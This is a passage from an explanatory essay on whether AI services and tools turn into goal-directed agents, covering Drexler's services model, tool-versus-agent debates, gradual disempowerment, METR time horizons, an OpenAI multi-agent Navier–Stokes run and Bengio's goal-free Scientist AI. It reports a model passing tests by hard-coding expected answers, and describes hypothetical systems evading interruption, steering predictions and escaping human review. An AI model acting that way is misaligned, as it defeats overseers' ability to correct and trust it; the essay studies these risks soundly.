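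The Frontier Red Team at the AI developer Anthropic had agents look for security flaws in software, which provides some evidence on the effects of splitting up a task. Agents that worked independently, each on a different section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). A coordinating group based on the same model found 266 using 27 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its finds were outside the core code to which the independent agents were restricted. Counting only flaws in the core code, the group found about one and a half times as many per token. This suggests that agents do worse when they cannot communicate, even on a task that looks easy to divide, but it does not show that a single unified agent would do better than a group.

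People use largely the same mental faculties for most tasks. Ngo argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging the services would be more efficient, and more efficient still if the merged system could learn new tasks without retraining. The result would be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about.

Drexler agrees that services would share some abilities, such as applying physical principles or recognising acceptable behaviour. He replies that no service needs all of them, and that people need a general ability to add competencies. His reply explains how separate services could work but does not show that they would be cheaper than a merged system.

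Even if merging is cheaper, the merged system might not be an agent. A commenter on Shah's summary suggested that generality and goal-directedness are probably independent. Developers could replace the algorithm inside every service with one very general learning algorithm without making any service more of an agent. An image classifier might improve enormously without ever considering a plan to take over other servers for their computing power. Shah mostly agreed, but added that if researchers found such an algorithm before services had spread through the economy, someone would probably use it to build a general agent, because doing so would still be profitable. On this view, generality makes a general agent easier to build, though it does not produce goals by itself.

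Companies will remove people to gain speed. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. Ngo expected narrow systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

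Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in research: participating in the work, guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring it for signs of danger. Participation can slow research down, but people can guide and monitor it from outside the central loop without delaying it. This argument is reasonable for basic research on algorithms, but Drexler explicitly excludes applications that act on the world, which include running a company.

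Shah expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time. He thought they would use AI advice much as he used Google Maps, which he almost always followed while checking for obvious mistakes. Ngo answered that such a person resembles a board of directors, with the AI system as chief executive. Boards do dismiss chief executives, but they first need to notice that something is wrong, and checking for obvious mistakes is a weak safeguard against subtle ones.

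Services need an overseer to combine them for each new task, and that overseer would need a broad understanding of the world. Ngo thought it would also need superhuman planning and very long training episodes. An episode is the stretch of activity over which a system is scored in training, and the overseer has to be scored on plans that take months or years to unfold. If the overseer acquired goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. It would then have both a goal of wide scope and a model of the world that covers power, even if none of the services had either.

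Drexler treats coordination as one more group of services. Consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading products are all tasks of limited scope and duration. Ngo had anticipated this answer and said that the real disagreement would then be about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one. Shah agreed that everything depended on how well tasks decompose. He also accepted that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, although people could still restrict the information each one received and watch which services it called.

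Ngo and Shah also reasoned from different precedents. Ngo pointed to the human species, the only known general intelligence, which consists of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah gave more weight to the history of technology, in which people have mostly built things for particular uses. Ngo expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, even if services came first. Drexler partly agrees, since he thinks someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that advanced services will by then help people control them.

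### The forecast after large language models

Drexler revisited his forecast in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its broad picture fitted reality well, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took this as evidence that general capabilities can support focused roles, since developers can adapt one model to many jobs through further training or instructions.

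He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that packing every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. Language models showed that intelligence could emerge without goals, but a suitable prompt could get the same models to play the role of an agent with goals, which he found far from reassuring.

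Language models also make his distinction between learning and competence less clear. After developers freeze a model's parameters for release, it can still learn an unfamiliar task from instructions and examples in its prompt, so testers can no longer assume that freezing the parameters also fixes what the model can do.

The forecast had an unusually well-documented test in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the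 work as done by 10,000 autonomous agents under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The task was bounded in the way Drexler expected. The official problem has four versions, two that would confirm smoothness and two that would refute it, and the staff gave these to separate groups of agents. Proving any version would end the work, and Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, could establish whether a proof was correct.

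OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that one internal model powered all the worker agents, and that staff switched them to a further trained version during the run. The agents differed in their instructions and in the messages they had received. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they adjusted their work as results came in. Each was therefore closer to a general agent with a bounded assignment than to one of Drexler's specialised components.

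Cost helps to explain this choice. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems that OpenAI attempted. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this would cost about $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. Drexler expected efficiency to favour focused components, and it may do so for a task that millions of people repeat every day. But it is hard to see how developers would recover the expense of training a specialist for a problem that needs solving only once, or where they would find the training data.

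The overseer that Ngo feared did not appear, because OpenAI's staff did much of its work. They chose the problems and wrote the prompts. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

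People took little direct part in the work within the groups. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours, an average of more than eight a second, which is too fast for any person to follow. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. In Drexler's terms, the staff had given up participation but kept guidance and monitoring.

Only some of his safeguards against collusion were present. There were many agents, but they shared a model and a training history, worked towards a common result and communicated for days. There is no sign that they tried to deceive anyone, and a false proof would have had to pass Lean's checks, which do not depend on the agents' honesty. Few other tasks have a check this good. Ten thousand copies of one model advising a government would offer much less protection than ten thousand different advisers, because the copies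 would probably share any flaw.

Drexler therefore largely predicted how people would use such systems but was wrong about what kind of systems they would be. This matters for safety because the limits on the Navier–Stokes run came mainly from the assignment and the staff. A system that can only translate will remain bounded whatever its owner asks of it, but the owner of a general model with tools could give it an open-ended assignment the next day.

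### Harm from many services with no single culprit

Even if every service kept to its task, the services together could lead society to an outcome nobody chose. Drexler's tropisms, tendencies towards self-preservation and growth that arise from many local incentives, are an early description of how this could happen. In a small example from the Navier–Stokes run, staff gave the agents more computing power partway through because the agents had succeeded on the easier problem. As far as OpenAI's account shows, none of the agents had to seek it.

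Drexler compares an economy of services to an ecosystem, and he is right that a diffuse system need not plan. Its effects could still be severe, since an ecosystem can destroy species without planning to. His account also assumes that software mostly survives by providing something valuable, but this protects people only as long as they are the customers.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed this last possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). In one of his stories, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and competition pushes firms to let it. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and become too complex for people to regulate. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water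 and breathable air. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it does not depend on any particular agent. If one company withdrew, others would take its place.

The story begins with tools in Karnofsky's sense, and no system has to change its nature suddenly for the rest to follow.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the story still requires a failure of alignment, meaning that the systems do not do what the people they work for want. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, so AI systems that served them well would warn them early and help them prevent it. This objection is serious for the later stages of the story, where the danger is obvious and everyone shares an interest in stopping it, but weaker for the earlier ones. A shareholder who receives an accurate warning can slow down one company, but the others will continue. Doing more would require an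 agreement between many companies and countries.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to respond to human needs. These losses can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that would have protected those workers.

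The argument that AI could gradually disempower people depends on how far their rights today rest on their usefulness, which is an open historical question. People can keep power without being useful. Retired people vote, and shareholders collect dividends from companies where they have never worked. With competent and loyal AI advisers, citizens might even defend their interests better than they do now. But votes and property are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. A government that lives on oil revenue can often ignore its citizens, and one that lived on the output of machines might be able to do the same.

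The distinction between agents and services captures one important moment in these stories, when a company lets its software make decisions instead of recommending them. It doesn't capture the case where managers keep the formal right to decide but approve every recommendation, because each service still returns a bounded result. The distinction between general systems and specialists captures even less. Thousands of specialists could replace a country's workers as thoroughly as one general model could, so what matters is the combined breadth of all the systems. To detect this kind of harm, a government would have to measure things that neither distinction describes, such as how much of its revenue still comes from people's work and whether a company could keep operating if it switched off its AI systems.

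## How tools and predictors turn into agents

A bounded service is a safeguard only while it stays bounded. Karnofsky gave the simplest reason to think it can stay bounded when he described a tool that displays the best action instead of executing it. He argued that wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can replace the acting with a display, and he believed that nearly all modern software allowed this. For example, Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, spoke its answers on television, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with a score beside each.

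Karnofsky also expected such a tool to be honest. Neither step instructs the program to bring anything about in the world, so misleading its user would serve no purpose. If more data would improve the plan, the tool can recommend that people collect them. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone in such a hurry would probably also ignore theories about making agents safe, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching agents.

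### What "display the plan" leaves out

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that the tool AI proposal sounds simple only when described in English. Karnofsky had sketched it as a program that tries every possible action and reports the best one, which is infeasible for any problem of realistic size. Even for the Rubik's Cube, a toy with a few fixed rules, researchers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. According to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky took for granted that the tool could work out what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find good plans without trying them all, and explain the chosen plan.

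Explaining a tool's recommendations to people is also a problem. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The explanation therefore has to leave things out, and the designers have to define what makes it good. Suppose they reward accurate predictions. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool tells him that he will soon die whatever he does. He kills himself in despair, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the tool may tell people falsehoods that lead them to act well.

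Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, developed this objection in *Tools versus agents*. A tool's disastrous plan for preventing human suffering would appear as a series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, rather than as "kill all humans". The user would depend on the tool's summary to learn where the steps led, and Armstrong thought that writing this summary was nearly the whole problem.

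These examples mostly involve a tool that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by what would happen if someone carried them out, and a separate routine reports the ranking. Drexler's rule keeps the same separation by scoring advice as if the client had accepted it. Designers can therefore remove the reason to deceive, at least in a program whose parts they can see and keep apart. But a summary can still unintentionally omit the one consequence that mattered.

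In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that software can be dangerous even if it has no goals and only searches for solutions that meet a programmer's criterion. The search ignores everything the criterion leaves out, so it can find a plan that meets the criterion but does terrible damage elsewhere. A person who understands the plan can refuse it. But if the software also decides where to search and how to spend its computing time, it might find that the best way to search begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. It could start doing this before it showed anyone a plan to refuse. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build the software openly as an agent, so that programmers could see which criteria determined its output.

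This kind of accident can happen only if the search models the people who could interrupt it and the software can act on something beyond its allotted processor. A route planner meets neither condition, but a language model that knows about data centres and can run commands on the machines around it might meet both.

### Advice that nobody checks

A tool and its user can come to act together as an agent without any change to the tool's code. The more often the tool's advice turns out well, the less reason the user has to check it, until the user carries out whatever it recommends. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies this point to Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool. So many drivers follow its routes that the routes change the traffic. Google collects data on how drivers respond and, Gwern assumes, keeps testing variations to see which ones increase use. He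 suggests that the service may therefore be a "secret agent" with a hidden reward.

YouTube is a clearer case. Its recommendation system used to predict the next video a person would watch. YouTube replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author said in 2019 that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state", and called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Both systems look like tools from the outside because they only display options, but the newer one chooses those options for their effect on people.

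Human checking can also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human partner mainly picked among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick.

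### Putting a predictor in a loop

Scaffolding changes a system more directly. Take the question-answering model from the five sample systems, and suppose that someone wants it to repair a program that miscalculates dates. One cycle works like this:

1. **Observation.** The scaffold runs the program's tests and writes the results into a prompt, together with the task and a list of commands the model may use. The prompt now shows that a test for 29 February has failed.
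2. **Proposal.** The model predicts how the text would continue. A competent programmer would look at the code next, so a likely continuation is a command to open the file that handles dates.
3. **Execution.** The scaffold recognises the command and runs it. The model has only produced text.
4. **New observation.** The scaffold adds the contents of the file to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the likely continuation is a correction to the rule for leap years.

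The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text. Each call to the model is a bounded service, but the loop as a whole chooses actions and adjusts them based on the results. In effect, the scaffold changes the last line of Karnofsky's program from "display" to "execute", and a simple one takes very little code. Gwern wrote that the risk of agent-like behaviour arising inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, imitate agents.

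A plain predictor makes a fragile agent. If it takes the right action 99% of the time and cannot recover from a wrong one, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Recovery is hard because the model learned from people, and competent people rarely get into the situations its mistakes create. Gwern gives an example from the game of Go. Programs that had learned only from human games could respond badly to a "ladder", a long chase. Good players abandon a ladder when they see it will fail, so the game records contained few of them.

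### Training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning on tasks that take hundreds of actions lets the model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Over thousands of tasks, the attempts that succeed tend to be those in which the model kept trying after a failure or found a way around an obstacle, so training strengthens the habit of choosing actions by their results, even if nobody writes a goal into the model.

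*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers intend it. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed a programming test by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had asked for this. The example is good evidence that training can make a model tend to seek a measured result by unwanted means. It is much weaker evidence of a goal that outlasts the task, since a model could be relentless about fixing one bug and indifferent to what happens after the bug is fixed.

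Training also makes the change from predictor to agent harder to reverse. Removing the scaffold from a plain predictor leaves just a predictor. If the developer has trained the model on long tasks, removing the scaffold takes away its means of acting, but the disposition to act as an agent remains in its parameters and will reappear in the next scaffold.

### When the best plan is an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong described how a tool's own advice could lead to it becoming an agent. When someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable planner its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan could then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more capable the tool, the better this plan becomes. This need not be explicit in the plan, which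 might consist of many steps that have this side effect, or arrange for people to keep coming back for advice and following it.

One reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that the tool could suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop as instructed. Another reader thought the argument required a tool that could reason about modifying itself. Armstrong accepted that his reasoning held only in a toy setting and that he did not yet know how far it would generalise.

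Saying that tools "want" to become agents makes his argument sound more sinister than it needs to be. A tool that ranks ways to clear a backlog of routine paperwork may put an AI agent first simply because an agent would be the cheapest method. The owner can then build one knowing exactly what the plan involves. Companies have already reached the same conclusion without consulting a tool.

### Why people choose agents

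Gwern explains their choice partly by cost. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. Let h be the share of the time that human review takes, and suppose the AI system's part becomes s times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

which approaches 1/h as s grows without limit. If a decision takes ten minutes and review accounts for five of them, an infinitely fast AI system at most doubles the speed. If review takes nine of the ten minutes, the gain is at most 10/9, or about 11%.

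Removing the reviewer therefore speeds up decisions by a larger factor as the AI system improves. In the first case, dropping the review would only double the speed. Once the system is 100 times as fast, its five minutes of analysis take three seconds. A decision then takes 303 seconds with the review and 3 seconds without it, so dropping the review makes the process 101 times as fast. High-frequency trading firms place orders within microseconds, so they cannot have a person review each one. Yudkowsky had made a related point against Karnofsky's claim that most software advises people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and people overlook such software because it runs without notifying them.

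By the same formula, review adds proportionally little delay to work that is already slow. If a drug trial lasts three years, a week of human review barely delays it, so a company gains almost nothing by skipping the review. A company can also hire more reviewers to work in parallel, which raises the number of decisions it makes per day even though each one takes as long as before.

Gwern also argues that systems learn better when they can choose their actions. Suppose a system must find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label changes from A to B. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 100 to locate the point to within 0.01. If it can choose the examples, it can check the label at the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Seven checks are enough, because 2⁷ = 128. In problems like this one, the number of examples needed for an error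 of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). AlphaGo similarly began by predicting human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions absent from the human games.

Much of what Gwern counts as action, however, happens inside the program. One of his main examples is attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. A translation system can use attention to give more weight to the most important words without having a goal for anything beyond the text it returns. His evidence strongly supports letting systems choose what to compute and what to learn from, but it gives much less support to the idea that a broad goal makes a system more intelligent.

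### Do agents have to be general, or the tools weak?

Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents offer no compelling value beyond what services could supply. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, tried in 2022 to reconcile this view with Gwern's. He noted that Drexler, unlike Gwern, distinguishes agents by the scope of their goals, so even high-frequency trading could remain a service. A trading firm could have people and AI systems work out the strategy in advance, then deploy a program that reacts to patterns in numbers and whose goal extends no further than the next number it outputs. A separate process could improve the program later.

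McCluskey was less confident about running a whole company. He imagined starting a pizza business, in which he could dictate the recipe and every policy to a few hundred employees. With thousands of employees, he would have to let them balance aims such as taste and health themselves. To expand further, he would become an investor who rewards companies for long-term profit and largely ignores how they pursue it. At each stage, keeping closer control would limit growth. He expected owners of AI systems to face the same temptation to loosen control, and predicted that human-level services would arrive anywhere from months to a decade before general systems with broad goals.

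Even an agent's intelligence may come mostly from prediction. Training on a fixed body of text is a very efficient way to turn computation into ability. In an early chatbot such as GPT-3.5, the predictor took nearly all of the training computation, and a comparatively light adjustment made it a useful assistant. McCluskey quotes a commenter who wrote, "The smart part is not the agent-y part." If that is right, Gwern was wrong to expect tools to be much less intelligent than agents. But the boundary between them would also be weaker, since people could turn an already intelligent predictor into an agent with little further training.

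Developers have also spent a growing share of computation on reinforcement learning since GPT-3.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, linked this shift to the recent acceleration in what agents could do.

### Agents by late 2026

AI companies have chosen to build agents. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft organised its 2025 developer conference around them, and Google announced agents that learn a task from one demonstration by a user. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run followed in 2026. These announcements and demonstrations show what companies want to sell, but not how much work customers have handed over to agents. The length of the tasks agents can finish is easier to measure.

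METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff put each model in a scaffold with tools and run it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the human completion time, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. H describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person would.

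GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours later that year and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in early 2026. In January 2026 she had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

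The pace has increased as well. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. *METR Time Horizons* had found the same rate months earlier and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computation. The November figures did not yet show a slowdown.

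The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

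These figures come mainly from well-specified tasks that a computer can score. METR's update added work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, so agents have improved fastest in work where a human reviewer adds least. In other work, people remain involved partly because agents still do it badly, and that reason will weaken as agents improve.

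### How stable the line is

How easily a service becomes an agent, and how easily others notice, depends on what has to change. Any customer who can send prompts to a general model can run it in a loop, which may look to the developer like ordinary requests. Training a model on long tasks takes a developer's money and computers, but an inspector will not detect the change by listing the model's permissions. A manager can also make a service act more like an agent by habitually approving every proposal it makes. This takes no extra resources, and others will notice only if they count how many proposals the manager refuses.

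Narrow systems are more resistant to these changes. If someone connects a genome-design model to laboratory equipment in a loop, the resulting agent still knows only DNA. A similar loop around a general language model takes only a few lines of code and can produce an agent that can plan how to get around its owners and its off-switch. The line between services and agents is therefore fairly firm for specialists but weak for general systems. Unless developers can design a general model that resists this change, it will remain a service only if everyone with access to it keeps choosing not to turn it into an agent.

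## Whether a general system can be built without goals

The classic design for a general system that doesn't act is the oracle, which only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how people might control one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Early researchers in this area mostly assumed a finished superintelligence, possibly with goals of its own, and asked how to contain it. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to train a system that never acquires goals. If they succeed, a system could contain a great deal of knowledge about power and off-switches without having any goal that would lead it to use that knowledge.

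### Answers that change what they predict

An oracle affects the world because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues note that an oracle trained to be accurate over the long term would score better in a more predictable world, so it might give answers that make the world more predictable. Even an oracle trained only to get each answer right can influence the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction.

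Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is high, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. If it is low, they leave their money in and the bank fails 5% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are then both accurate, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Whatever makes the oracle choose one also decides whether the bank is likely to survive.

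A predictor's influence on the events it forecasts can build up over many predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Publishing a forecast changes the odds, so that any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step proves correct. A forecaster could steer the number to a target by saying 75% whenever the number is below it and 25% whenever the number is above it, and every forecast would still be accurate. Accuracy alone therefore does not rule out a hidden goal.

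### Averaging over theories

The Scientist AI that Bengio and his co-authors propose has a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what causes what, stated in ordinary or formal language so that people can read them. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer.

The world model weights each theory T by its Bayesian posterior, the probability of the theory given the data D:

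P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / Σ P(D | T′) × P(T′)

Here P(D | T) measures how well the theory fits the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over all theories T′. P(T) is the prior, which favours simplicity by halving for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions, using those weights. The result is called the posterior predictive:

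P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose a factory asks whether a new solvent will injure its workers, and two theories fit the existing data equally well. Theory A implies a 1% chance of injury and theory B a 60% chance. Theory A is one bit shorter, so its posterior probability is 2/3 and theory B's is 1/3. The average weighted by these probabilities is (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 60%), or about 21%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1%. If the factory rejects any solvent with more than a 5% chance of injury, it would reject this one given the weighted average but accept it given the 1% estimate.

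The factory then runs a test whose result had a 90% chance under theory A and a 30% chance under theory B. The odds in favour of A rise from 2:1 to 6:1, and the estimated chance of injury falls to about 9%. A second, independent test with the same result raises the odds to 18:1 and lowers the estimate to about 4%, so the factory accepts the solvent. Averaging has made the factory run two extra tests if A is true, but has probably prevented an injury if B is true.

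When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training often produces a network that relies on just one, because it can usually score as well that way as by spreading its belief across all of them. Bengio and colleagues would instead use training objectives that push the network to cover every plausible explanation.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate it. The world model can generate as many practice examples for this network as computing power allows. Go shows why this could work. Its rules fit on a page of code, while playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo could generate its own practice games from those rules. But the rules of Go were known in advance, and researchers have had less success when a system must learn its world model from data.

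Much of what people write is mistaken or self-interested, and a language model learns to predict all of it. When learning from human writing, the Scientist AI would instead record that a certain author wrote "the solvent is safe", and treat the solvent's safety as a separate, unobserved fact that might explain why the author wrote it. The author's wish to sell the solvent might also explain it. A user could then ask whether the solvent is safe, rather than what a person would say about it. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argued that people could trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, although it might still withhold knowledge.

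That trust depends on the system learning what "is true" means in subjects where it rarely has direct measurements. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect it to learn this because a single fact can explain many people's claims more compactly than a separate account of each speaker can. They treat this expectation as an assumption that experiments still have to support.

### Which part of agency to remove

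Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goals. Their Scientist AI would keep its intelligence, but its only affordance would be to report probabilities. It would have no goals, since a system that always reports the correct probability cannot favor one outcome over another. They think removing one part of agency would prevent most loss of control, but they restrict both affordances and goals because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might fail.

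Developers can intervene by removing a system's goals or by building a specialist, which limits its intelligence. The choice depends partly on the drawbacks of each approach. Limiting what a system knows gives up much of what makes general systems useful. Developers can keep that usefulness if they remove goals instead, but they then have to show that a large network has no goals when its answers may not reveal them.

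Intelligence and agency are also harder to separate than the scheme suggests. Predicting how a skilled hacker would break into a network takes much of the skill needed to do it. A general predictor without goals would need to have that skill but never use it for its own purposes. Removing a system's goals therefore leaves its dangerous abilities in place, and the system could use them if the goals returned.

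### How goals could return

A system can acquire goals if training rewards it for what happens in the world. The Scientist AI's developers would fix its data and training objective in advance, so that training changes only the network's parameters. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would also bar developers from choosing between saved versions of the network based on how its predictions turned out after release. Developers could add later observations only to the data for a new training run. These restrictions remove the most direct source of hidden goals, but they also rule out the common commercial practice of improving a product based on how users respond.

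They call the property they want consequence invariance. Roughly, if the evidence does not distinguish between two futures, training must treat them alike. In the example of the moving number, up and down are mirror images. A predictor with this symmetry that leaned upwards at −3 would have to lean downwards equally strongly at 3, so it could not steer the number towards 10 from both sides. It could still steer towards 0, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they leave open.

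If several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal could determine which one the system gave. The Bayesian objective normally has a unique solution. But the probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X is impossible, this becomes 0/0 and any answer satisfies the objective. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises.

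To avoid a self-fulfilling prediction, a user could ask how likely a bank would be to fail if the system's answer were deleted before anyone read it. That question has a single answer, but the answer may be wrong if depositors do read it. A second copy of the system would estimate whether publishing the answer could cause harm.

The 2026 design handles published forecasts by having the predictor estimate what would happen if each possible forecast were released. Separate software then chooses among the forecasts that would come true. It must use written criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm, so here it would publish 5%. The complete system does favour one outcome, but people have chosen that preference and auditors can read it.

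An agent has to keep track of its goals and its situation. The Scientist AI would carry nothing over from one question to the next. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from clues in the question, so the designers recommend leaving out any reference to the AI itself. This is easy for a question about chemistry, but harder when the system's job is to check the behaviour of other AI systems, which is one of its main intended uses.

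The world model might favour a theory that explains the data but also contains a hidden agenda, meaning instructions that serve some other purpose. Ten extra bits of instructions would make the theory 1,024 times less probable under the prior, and an agenda would probably need many more. This is a good reason to doubt that the model would favour a working theory with an agenda added. The argument is weaker if a short theory leads to agents without any additions, as the laws of physics eventually led to people. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that a system can model a malicious agent without becoming one. If it gave such a theory substantial weight, it would also predict more harm and withhold more answers.

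Requests for plans remain a problem even with these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward, and that a plan for a difficult goal may exploit a loophole in the safety rules. They rely on another copy of the system to reject plans that would be harmful under any plausible reading of those rules.

### Hidden goals in an imperfect network

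Most of these arguments describe a system that computes the posterior exactly. A real network makes errors, such as failing to find an important theory. If the world model never generates theory B in the solvent example, averaging gives 1%, the same as relying on theory A alone. Bengio and colleagues would give the system all existing scientific theories to consider, but they accept that no feasible search is guaranteed to find every good one.

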